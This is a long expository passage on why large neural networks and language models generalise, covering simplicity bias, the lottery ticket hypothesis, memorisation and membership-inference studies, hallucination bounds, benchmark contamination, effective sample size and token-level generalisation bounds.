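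### A soft preference for simple solutions

The minimum-norm solution is an example of what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. A model can represent almost anything, but among the solutions that fit the data, training tends to produce the simpler ones. A polynomial of degree 150, penalised in the same way as his polynomial of degree 15, fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise perfectly. Zhang and colleagues found the same behaviour in image networks.

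Wilson supports the idea with a bound that depends on how far one can compress the trained model. If the model compresses to C bits and training used n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

held-out error ≤ training error + √[ (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

where error is the share of wrong answers. With 50,000 examples, a model that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a held-out error at most 24 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence. The small Inception network, stored uncompressed at 32 bits per weight, would get a bound of about 1,900 percentage points, which is worthless. The number of weights therefore matters only through the compressed size. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to smaller sizes after training than smaller ones do. He also cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network happened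 to fit the data, and the result generalised about as well as a normally trained network. If so, much of the preference comes from the network's design, because simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations based on simplicity lack the kind of theorem that classical theory relied on. Classical theory proves that a small class of models generalises, whichever member training picks. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model, which also depends on the language used to describe it. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter, but it can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in any way. Bounds like Wilson's are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible, which depends on the data. Wilson's bound still holds as a guarantee for a particular trained model, but a full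 explanation would also have to say why photographs or text have patterns that networks can capture in a compressible form.

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that transformers prefer simple solutions and that this preference can lead them to the wrong rule. They trained transformers and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on strings of bits. In one task, the correct answer was the majority among 5 particular bits out of 20, and the researchers randomly flipped some input bits in the 2,000 training examples. At modest noise levels, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But when the rule was a random function of a few bits, transformers typically settled on a simpler, wrong rule that did almost as well on noisy data.

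Paren (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Sometimes less is more*, using rules that depend on whether a hidden subset of bits has an odd or even sum. Transformers handled noise better and overfitted less than plain networks, although they had about 35 times as many weights. The transformers also failed to learn complex rules that predicted the answer very well, even with a great deal of data. Paren trained them with weight decay and dropout and the plain networks without either, so their resistance to overfitting did not come from their design alone.

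A stronger preference for simplicity does not always improve generalisation. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with SAM, a method that looks for weights that can change slightly while the loss stays low. On transformers, SAM had the weaker simplicity preference and generalised better.

### Lottery tickets

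A popular explanation for the success of huge models, which highfrequency was arguing against on Hacker News, is the lottery ticket hypothesis. The popular version is that a large network contains a vast number of small subnetworks, a few of which happen to start with weights that suit the task. Training finds these "winning tickets", so a bigger network has a better chance of success because it contains more subnetworks.

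Frankle and Carbin's original experiments were narrower. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) describe the procedure in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. One trains the full network, removes weights by a standard pruning method, resets the remaining weights to their starting values, and trains this smaller network alone. The smaller network reaches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. In *A Retrospective for "Lessons Learned from The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis"*, Frankle summarises the finding as showing that small vision networks contain subnetworks that can train to full accuracy with far fewer parameters. The idea came from doubts about the common belief that networks need so many parameters to learn.

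The finding concerns which networks can be trained. It might help to explain why large networks are easier to train, but it leaves open why either the full network or the ticket does well on new data. A network's starting weights, and so its subnetworks, are the same whether the labels are real or random. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the network trained on real labels generalised while the one trained on random labels only memorised, so the tickets alone cannot account for the difference. Finding a ticket also requires training the full network first, so the data has already helped to choose which weights stay. By 2023, according to Jeffares and van der Schaar, Frankle himself no longer thought people should work on lottery tickets as a research area.

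### Before the fit is exact

The main objection to the learner view is that its best evidence comes from models trained until they fit their data exactly, while language model pretraining usually stops far short of that. GPT-3's training loss, for example, stayed close to its held-out loss, so it was far from zero. Results about which exact fit training produces do not apply directly to a model that never fits its data exactly.

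Jeffares and van der Schaar add that double descent generally does not appear when researchers train language models of increasing size. They suggest that stopping early and other forms of regularisation (anything that discourages complicated fits) may remove the peak. Another explanation, from the data view, is that language models are trained on too much text to come near the threshold. A language model's threshold depends on how much text it can store. Large, heavily regularised models trained on small corpora would be a more direct test.

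Supporters of the learner view can reply that simplicity preferences act from the start of training. In the example with one real feature and 10,000 junk features, gradient descent learns the real feature much faster because it varies much more. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes about 10% of the remaining error in the real feature's weight, but uses the junk features to fit only about 0.1% of the remaining noise. After 50 steps, the model has learned more than 99% of the real pattern and only 5% of the noise. Stopping there would give a good model that is far from an exact fit. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites some evidence of a similar order in language models, a 2024 study in which models like BERT learned simple functions first.

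In that example, longer training would eventually fit the noise as well. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, found a case in which it does not, given enough examples. They trained a network with 10,000 neurons and about 60,000 weights on data with five inputs, where the output was a linear function of the inputs plus noise. They varied the number of examples and trained each time until the weights settled. With few examples, the network fitted them exactly and had a much higher held-out loss than ordinary least squares. Above roughly 3,000 examples, it stopped fitting them exactly, although it still had about 20 weights per example at that point. It ended close to the least-squares solution, with a held-out loss near the noise level.

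The mechanism works in the earliest steps of training. When the starting weights are very small, the neurons turn towards certain directions before they grow. With few examples, chance patterns create many such directions, and the neurons spread out enough to fit the noise. With many examples, the chance patterns average out, leaving only a few directions, all close to the true relationship. The neurons bunch together, and the wide network behaves like a narrow one. With 500 examples, 69% of the neurons pointed well away from the least-squares direction, while with 5,000 examples, 91% were closely aligned with it.

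Boursier and Flammarion prove a version of this result in which the number of examples needed grows roughly as d³ log d, where d is the number of inputs, and does not depend on the network's width. Extra neurons therefore do no harm, which must be true if the learner view is to explain the largest models. But the same network overfitted when trained on 500 examples, so its size was not enough without plentiful data, and the result also supports the data view.

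The proof covers only a linear relationship, a network with one hidden layer, special starting weights and a restricted kind of data. The experiments relaxed some of these conditions, and the same behaviour appeared with a more complex relationship and with Adam, a training method widely used for language models. Boursier and Flammarion note similar thresholds in image generators and in transformers that learn new tasks from examples in their prompts. They say a theoretical analysis of those cases is not yet possible, and that the cause could be early alignment, the instability of exact fits under large training steps, or something else.

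## The third view: language models do overfit, and the average loss hides it

Supporters of the hidden-overfitting view accept that held-out loss keeps falling as language models grow. Simple arithmetic shows how much that average can hide.

Suppose a model has an average loss of 2 nats on a corpus of 300 billion tokens and then memorizes 300 million of them, about as much text as 3,000 novels. Its loss on those tokens falls to zero, but they make up a thousandth of the corpus, so the average training loss falls by 0.002 nats. The held-out loss need not change, and the training curve from a single pass over the corpus would not show the drop.

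Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a definition that makes this exact. The memorisation of a training example is

P(right answer on it, after training on all the data) − P(right answer on it, after training on all the data except this example)

The score is zero if the model would have got the example right without training on it. Feldman shows that the average score over the training examples equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap in error rate. A gap of 0.1 percentage points could therefore mean that the model memorised every example slightly, or that it fully memorised one example in a thousand and nothing else.

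### Storing text while held-out loss still falls

In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters repeatedly on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top prediction given the text before it. Larger models needed fewer passes to memorise 90% of the corpus. They had also generally memorised more of it by the time held-out loss, the usual sign of overfitting, first rose.

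This measure is the same as accuracy on the training text, as Tirumala and colleagues acknowledge, and it counts tokens that anyone could guess. A larger model also predicts unseen text better, so part of its higher score comes from general predictive ability rather than memorization. Feldman's definition would subtract that part, but it requires retraining the model without the example.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, came close to doing this at a larger scale. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, after inserting book passages, biographies and test questions. They first removed matching documents from the corpus, then inserted each text a randomly chosen number of times (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). Any difference between texts with 0 copies and texts with 16 must then come from the copies.

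Recall rose with the number of copies. After 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus gave missing personal details almost perfectly when the query supplied most of a biography, but did much worse when the query gave only a name. For Wikipedia passages, the same model's loss was noticeably lower after 4 copies, but the model began reproducing them word for word only after 16.

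The larger model also memorised more than the smaller one when given the same number of copies of a text. Training on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion weakened memorisation of the same inserted texts. Timing had a strong effect too. A model with 1 billion parameters did not retain texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it retained texts that appeared only in the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-1B, another model of about this size, did much of its memorising early in training. The two results are compatible if the texts that Pythia retained kept recurring.

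Together, the inserted copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the models trained on them.

Similar patterns appear in code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) counts a function as memorised only if the model reproduces it almost word for word and a reference model does not. By this measure, OLMo-3-7B memorised up to 50% less than a larger model trained on identical data. The reference model also produced near-copies, at rates of up to 4.3% for Rust functions, though some of these may be boilerplate predictable from context. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites evidence of the same problem in ordinary text, where models can sometimes complete a passage word for word without having seen that exact passage. Software licences were the most common texts that its own model completed. Raw rates of verbatim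 recall therefore overstate memorisation unless they are compared with a baseline such as Hubble's texts with 0 copies.

Developers can also reduce verbatim recall directly. *Apertus* used a modified loss that skips some tokens, so the model never trains on a complete run of text. Some book passages appeared up to 128 times in the training data, yet the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters reproduced them no better than passages from books they had never seen. The models may still have learned facts from the repeated passages.

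Memorization and a rising held-out loss can also occur together. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes further training of existing models on invented documents mixed with web text. With repeated passes, the loss on held-out invented documents fell and then rose, while the models increasingly reproduced the endings of the invented documents they had trained on.

### Facts that a corpus states only once

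A corpus of a trillion tokens may contain thousands of examples of how to state a birthday but mention a particular village doctor's birthday only once. For that fact, the model has as little data to learn from as a model trained on the table of patients.

Feldman argues that good predictions on such data require memorisation. In his model, data consists of many small groups, such as photographs of one bird species from an unusual angle, and a learner cannot classify a group's members reliably until it has seen one of them. Some groups are so rare that a second member will almost never appear. Others make up about one in n of all cases, where n is the number of training examples, so new members will appear fairly often. A learner that has seen only one example from a group cannot tell which kind of group it is, so to do well on the more common groups it has to memorise the outliers too.

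He works out the cost for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of item, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. The average true frequency of these kinds is 0.47/n, so each one that the learner fails to fit costs about 0.47/n in error on new data. With ten equally common classes, ignoring all of them adds about 7 percentage points to a best possible error of about 15%. (The product of 0.47 and 17% is 8 points, but a guess is right a tenth of the time.)

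Even a label that turns out to be wrong can be worth memorising if it is the only one available and was more likely to be right than any other. Feldman also cites image classifiers trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of any single example. Their accuracy was 98% on handwritten digits and 82.7% on house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without it. Part of that drop in accuracy may come from the noise that privacy methods add to training.

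The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes later theory that supports Feldman on examples that are the only ones of their kind, but finds it unclear how far the results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends his argument, suggesting that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If Feldman is right, this kind of memorisation widens the generalisation gap but lowers held-out error, so it is overfitting only in the weak sense.

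Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect facts that appear once to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, with these invented counts:

| People | Mentions of each birthday | Statements |
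|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 | 50 million |
| 10 million | 3 | 30 million |
| 20 million | 1 | 20 million |

The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of statements. Here it is 20 million out of 100 million, or 20%. If one statement were removed at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus did not give that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source should therefore concern someone missing from the corpus about 20% of the time. Alan Turing devised this estimate of how much a sample has missed.

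For those people a model can only guess, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, m is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training statements and δ measures miscalibration. Here that gives 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% minus δ. They also prove that a well-calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the bound is nearly tight.

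The bound covers models after pretraining, the main phase of next-token prediction. A model can escape it by being badly calibrated, for example by always answering "I don't know", or by overfitting completely. A model that only repeats random statements from an accurate corpus never says anything false. In the example, its δ is about 0.2, enough to cancel the bound, because it gives all its probability to statements in the corpus, while only about 80% of new statements would match one of them.

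So the theorem does not show that language models overfit. Most of the errors it predicts concern people the corpus never mentions, and the number of people mentioned once is used only to estimate how many such people there are. The theorem does expose a limit of the data view, because a larger corpus may not lower the singleton rate. If a corpus ten times as large has ten times as many people mentioned once, the rate stays at 20%.

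Kalai and Vempala add in an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause such errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. Miao and Kearns tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) by varying the share of facts seen once. Hallucination in their simulations followed the prediction, according to a summary by Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026).

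Uzunoglu and colleagues question the original assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, since in science some guesses are much better than others. They trained models on data about materials and gene regulation, controlling the share of facts that appeared only once, and tested them on results published after the models' original training data ended. A higher share of these facts consistently led to more correct discoveries. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated.

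### Test questions in the training data

The third part of the case concerns benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. If the test questions were in the training data, a model may get a high score from memory.

The Hubble experiment shows the effect under controlled conditions. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. The models did no better on other questions from the same benchmarks, apart from small gains in a few cases. On WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, they did worse on slightly altered versions of leaked questions than on questions they had never seen. The models overfit in the strong sense, but only to a few hundred or a few thousand questions.

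Commercial models show signs of leakage too. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Another reason was that OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models had often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

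*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tries to measure how much leaked questions add to scores. It covers four Chinese base models (models that have only been through pretraining) and 20 benchmarks. Some of the models wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, although these were nowhere in the input. The study counted a question as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched. It then recalculated each model's average score with the leaked questions marked wrong:

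| Base model | HumanEval leaked (coding) | OpenBookQA leaked (science) | GSM8K leaked (school maths) | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

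ERNIE falls from first place to last. The corrected score can understate a model's ability, since the model might have answered some leaked questions correctly without having seen them. It can also overstate that ability, because the correction misses questions that the model learned but did not write out exactly.

A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, for example by writing many similar ones. According to the research group Epoch AI, the coding benchmark DeepSWE consists of tasks written from scratch to limit leakage. A newer test, MaxxBench, makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 of them. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between the original and changed tasks, the pass rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The study attributes these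 drops to overfitting to familiar tasks. But some of the drop could also have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder, and the comparison includes no model known not to have been tuned to the originals.

The same study found that Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned grading rules that were not in its instructions in 9 of 63 tasks on another benchmark, while its predecessor did so in 1. One set of rules gave the ranges of the four voices in a choral piece, which a model might also know from music textbooks.

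Tuning can make a model worse at related work. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compares seven models before and after further training of this kind. Their overall pass rate on three other coding benchmarks fell from 52.4% to 43.1%. About half of the new failures were formatting errors, such as wrapping the answer in tags that the grading program could not read, and the rest were real mistakes. The effect varied with model size. Two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters both gained more than 13% on the target benchmark, but on a test of writing single functions, the smaller one fell from 52.9% to 5.8% while the larger one rose from 64.1% to 66.6%.

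New test questions reduce the problem. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed hidden parts of established test questions much more often than hidden parts of newly generated ones.

### How much trace one reading leaves

Supporters of the data view can reply that these cases are exceptions, because they involve repeated texts, late training or deliberate tuning. If ordinary pretraining caused overfitting, a model should respond differently to texts it trained on than to similar texts it did not train on. Membership inference tests for this difference by guessing, usually from the model's loss, whether a text was in the training data.

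The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1. Simple tests do poorly because some texts are much harder to predict than others. Suppose losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across texts, and training on a text lowers its loss by 0.05 nats. If the losses are normally distributed, the AUC is only 0.53.

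A stronger test compares the model's loss on a text with the losses of many similar models, some trained on that text and some not. This corrects for most of the variation in how hard texts are to predict. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to run this test. For models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for one pass over 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It did not rise steadily with size, and the largest model had an AUC of 0.553.

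Of the 1,000 texts that the test flagged most confidently in one model, 713 really were training texts. Yet even the one that the model was most likely to reproduce would have taken more than 230,000 attempts to appear with 90% probability. A model can therefore retain a detectable trace of a text that it is very unlikely to reproduce.

Simpler tests do worse still. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compares texts from just before and just after a point late in the first pass of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. No test had an AUC significantly above 0.5. The Hubble model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, shows how this changes with repetition. These are AUCs for a test based on the loss alone:

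| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Test questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On average, a model keeps only a faint trace of a text it read once among hundreds of billions of tokens, and a clear trace of one it read 64 times. This is good evidence for the data view, but the AUC is an average, and it could stay near 0.5 even if a model memorised one text in a thousand perfectly.

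The evidence from Hayes and colleagues also depends on the ratio of training data to parameters. When they kept the corpus at about 8.3 million examples and made the model larger, training texts became steadily easier to detect. Their single-pass models had 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 1.7, and it had more than 170 times as many parameters as the largest of those models. Membership inference on small models therefore cannot rule out much stronger traces of the training texts in a model like GPT-3.

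### Three problems with one name

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "overfitting" to mean a rising held-out loss, memorization of particular texts, or tuning to a benchmark. A huge corpus helps much more with some of these than with others.

Training mostly on fresh text can prevent held-out loss from rising. Aitchison's argument explains why, and none of the evidence for hidden overfitting contradicts it. In the experiments of Tirumala and colleagues and in *FictionalQA*, held-out loss rose after models were trained repeatedly on small collections.

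Training on a huge corpus can make a model memorize particular texts less, but it can't prevent memorization. In Hubble, a larger corpus weakened recall only because the number of copies of each text stayed the same. A larger web crawl also brings in more copies of popular texts, so removing duplicates or changing the loss may reduce memorization more than adding data.

A larger corpus does not prevent tuning to a benchmark, which happens when developers use benchmark results to choose later training data or decide which version of a model to release. A larger crawl can also make leakage more likely because it includes more pages that discuss published test questions. The remedy is to test on new questions.

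Two models can also have the same held-out loss and behave differently. Suppose that one token in a million is a birthday, and that one model predicts every birthday correctly with certainty while another spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Their losses on those tokens differ by ln 365, or 5.9 nats, but their average losses differ by only 0.000006 nats. The second model could make up that difference by predicting commas very slightly better. Something similar happened with the Hubble models. Those trained with and without the inserted texts did about equally well on general tests, but only those trained with the texts could fill in the missing details of the biographies.

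## How many independent examples does a corpus contain?

The data view works only if the number of independent examples is large compared with the size of the model. If every token counted as one independent example, GPT-3 would have had 1.7 examples per weight. If a whole document counted as only one, and documents averaged 1,000 tokens, it would have had 300 million examples, or one for every 580 weights. In that case, fresh text alone could hardly explain why GPT-3 did not overfit.

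The learner view is consistent with either number, but the smaller one would support it better, because something other than the data would then have to constrain the weights. The hidden-overfitting view does not depend on the total, because some facts appear only once even in a huge corpus.

### Why tokens are not independent draws

Two examples are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, which is nearly true of patients from different towns. Neighbouring words are far from independent because they share a document. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) points out that a text normally has one author, one genre and one topic.

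A page about bread that has used the word "flour" will probably use it again. The linguist Kenneth Church found in 2000 that if a topical word has probability p of appearing in a document, the probability that it appears twice is closer to p/2 than to p². A word found in one document in a thousand would therefore appear twice in about one document in 2,000. If its occurrences were independent, that would be about one in a million.

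Some words cluster much more than others. In the text that *Beyond word frequency* (2009) analyses, "theory" and "also" each occur about once every 820 words. If a word turned up at random, the gaps between its uses would follow an exponential distribution. That distribution fits the gaps for "also" almost perfectly (R² = 0.99) but fits those for "theory" badly (R² = 0.49), because "theory" comes in bursts.

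Neighbouring predictions also share most of their input. To predict the 501st token of a page, a model reads the 499 tokens it read to predict the 500th, plus one more.

Aitchison's argument that fresh batches give unbiased gradients still holds as long as each document is new to the model and goes into a single batch. A batch of 1,000 tokens from one page gives the right gradient on average, but usually a noisier one than 1,000 tokens from 1,000 pages. The argument weakens a little if a developer spreads a long book over several batches, because the weights already depend on the earlier chapters when the model trains on the later ones.

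### A formula from survey statistics

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they test whole classes of pupils. Thirty pupils from one class tell them less about a country's schools than thirty pupils from thirty schools. Suppose that each measurement has variance σ², that any two measurements in the same group of m have correlation ρ, and that different groups are independent. The average over one group then has variance

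(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where independent measurements would give σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For documents of 1,000 tokens, the design effect is 11 if ρ is 0.01 and 101 if ρ is 0.1. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would be worth 27 billion independent examples in the first case and 3 billion in the second. These are the results per weight for GPT-3, for Chinchilla and for the median models in the compilation by Huang and colleagues:

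| Model | Tokens per weight | Effective examples per weight, ρ = 0.01 | Effective examples per weight, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 0.16 | 0.017 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Median dense model, 10 to 100 billion weights | 210 | 19 | 2.1 |
| Median dense model, 1 to 10 billion weights | 1,040 | 95 | 10 |

The typical recent model would still have more effective examples than weights at either value of ρ. GPT-3 would not at either.

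This is only an analogy, and there is no agreed value of ρ for text. The formula describes the precision of an average, whereas a language model learns a very complicated function. The correlation also depends on what is measured: it is high for uses of "theory" and close to zero for uses of "also". *LESS* (2024), a paper on choosing training examples, considers the same structure for gradients, with each token's gradient equal to a part shared by the whole sequence plus independent noise. It calls independent noise implausible, because the tokens in a passage are related in meaning, and says that a realistic model of the correlations appears difficult to build.

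Because the formula assumes a constant correlation, it also counts a document as at most 1/ρ independent examples (100 if ρ is 0.01), however long the document is. Correlations in real text fade with distance, so this limit is probably too low. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) uses artificial data in which each value depends only on the one before, so the correlation is ρ between neighbours, ρ² at two steps and so on. The effective sample size is then n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.8, a sequence of 1,000 values counts as about 111 independent ones, compared with 1.25 under the design-effect formula.

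In these experiments, stronger dependence meant a higher error for the same amount of data. But the error curves for different values of ρ coincided when plotted against effective sample size. Dependence slowed learning by a constant factor but did not change the exponent, which describes how fast error falls as data grows.

### The count depends on what the model is learning

Suppose a model has to learn what share of web pages are recipes. Each page is one example, even if it has 1,000 tokens. If the model has to learn that "an" comes before a vowel sound, every "an" on a page is a useful example, and it hardly matters that they come from the same page.

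Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, make this precise for many independent sequences, which they consider closer to language models' training data than one long sequence. The cautious approach is to count each sequence as one example. If the sequences "mix", meaning that tokens become nearly independent of earlier ones after a certain number of steps, theorists can instead estimate the number of examples by dividing the total number of tokens by that number of steps. Many interesting sequences do not mix, and Shekhtman and colleagues give human dialogue as an example.

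Dividing by the mixing time can also be far too pessimistic. The usual proof cuts the data into blocks of k steps and divides the sample size by k. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) points out that this is correct in the worst case, where the data consists of each example repeated k times.

Shekhtman and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the squared error in a model's parameters shrinks roughly like p/(NT), where p is the number of parameters, N the number of sequences and T the number of tokens in each. This is the same rate as with NT independent examples. The sequences do not have to mix, but the model must be able to represent the true process exactly, and longer sequences must keep adding information about every parameter. A parameter for the share of pages that are recipes fails this last condition, because the text after a page's first few lines adds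 almost no information about it.

They apply the result to four fairly simple cases. The closest to a language model is a sequence model with a simplified form of attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from earlier tokens. The theorem shows that dependence alone is not a reason to divide the number of tokens by 1,000. It doesn't show that GPT-3 had 300 billion effective examples, because no language model can exactly represent the process that produces web text.

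The length of the sequences in a corpus also matters. *Learning from many trajectories* (2022) argues that many short sequences should behave much like independent data, even if the tokens within each sequence are highly dependent. With the same total amount of data, learning from longer sequences can work less well in the worst case. In this respect, a trillion tokens of short web pages is a better corpus than a trillion tokens of long novels.

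### Guarantees that count documents

Generalisation bounds use these counts to give guarantees about a particular model. Wilson's compression bound, for instance, uses the ratio of the model's compressed size to the number of independent examples to limit the gap between training and held-out error. Applying it directly to text requires treating whole documents as the examples.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) explains why bounds that treat documents as the independent examples worked so poorly. A corpus has few documents compared with the model's weights, so the bound is useful only if the model can be compressed to a very small size. A 2023 paper achieved this for a version of GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3, by training only a small number of adjustable values. The bound therefore applied to a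 model whose output began "th he the startedt at its". For ordinary models the bound was vacuous, meaning that it guaranteed no better performance than random guessing.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) write in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that the necessary compression is more than a factor of 100, and that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents.

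### Guarantees that count tokens

Lotfi and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the corpus as a martingale, a sequence like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The gambler may base each bet on everything that has happened so far, so the bets are not independent, but the expected gain on the next one is always zero.

Given the text so far, a fixed model has an expected loss on the next token, averaged over the tokens that could plausibly follow, and an actual loss on the token that does follow. The difference between the two has an expected value of zero, whatever the earlier text. By Azuma's inequality, if these differences all have a limited range, their sum over m tokens is rarely much further from zero than √m times that range. Their average therefore shrinks like 1/√m.

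That covers a model fixed in advance. Training chooses the model after looking at the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all candidate models at once. Lotfi and colleagues give each model a share of the permitted failure probability, with larger shares for models that have shorter descriptions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h then satisfies

average expected loss ≤ average training loss + Δ √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ]

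The terms are:

- The average expected loss runs over the m contexts in the corpus. For each one, it is the loss that h would have on average if the next token were a fresh draw after the same context.
- The average training loss is the loss on the tokens that really came next, in bits per token.
- Δ is the range of the loss on one token. Since −log p has no upper limit, Lotfi and colleagues mix the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing, which caps it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and α = 0.1, Δ is about 18 bits.
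- P(h) is the share for model h. The term ln(1/P(h)) is at most about 0.69 times the compressed size of the model in bits.
- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, 0.05 in their calculations.

They apply this to LLaMA2-70B, Meta's model with 70 billion weights, after rounding each weight to 2 bits. The model then takes up 140 billion bits, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 97 billion. The corpus is Amber, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. Dividing 97 billion by twice the number of tokens gives 0.040, and the square root is 0.20. With Δ at 18 bits, the gap could be at most 3.6 bits per token. If the bound counted 1,000-token documents instead of tokens, the square root would be 6.4. The bound would then allow a gap of more than 100 bits per token, although random guessing has a loss of only 15 bits.

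These are the bounds that Lotfi and colleagues report for three sizes of the model, all at 2 bits per weight:

| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on share of wrong top guesses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.6% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 56.2% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

All three are real guarantees for models that people use. But the guarantee weakens as the model grows, even though the training loss falls, so the bound cannot explain why larger models predict better.

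Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the last k tokens, and found that they did worse than GPT-2. The best Markov chain (k = 1) had a bound of 10.5 bits on a corpus of 9 billion tokens. With k = 4, the table of counts was so large that the bound rose to 22.4. A compressed GPT-2 with a context of 1,024 tokens had a bound of 7.6. In another test, they trained GPT-2 models on sequences with a pattern and on random ones, then compressed the models. Recall of the random sequences fell far faster than recall of the patterned ones. A model that predicts well after heavy compression is therefore probably relying mostly on patterns.

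### Old contexts and new ones

The main limit of the token-level bound is that its left-hand side covers only new next tokens after contexts already in the corpus, so the bound doesn't directly guarantee performance on new contexts.

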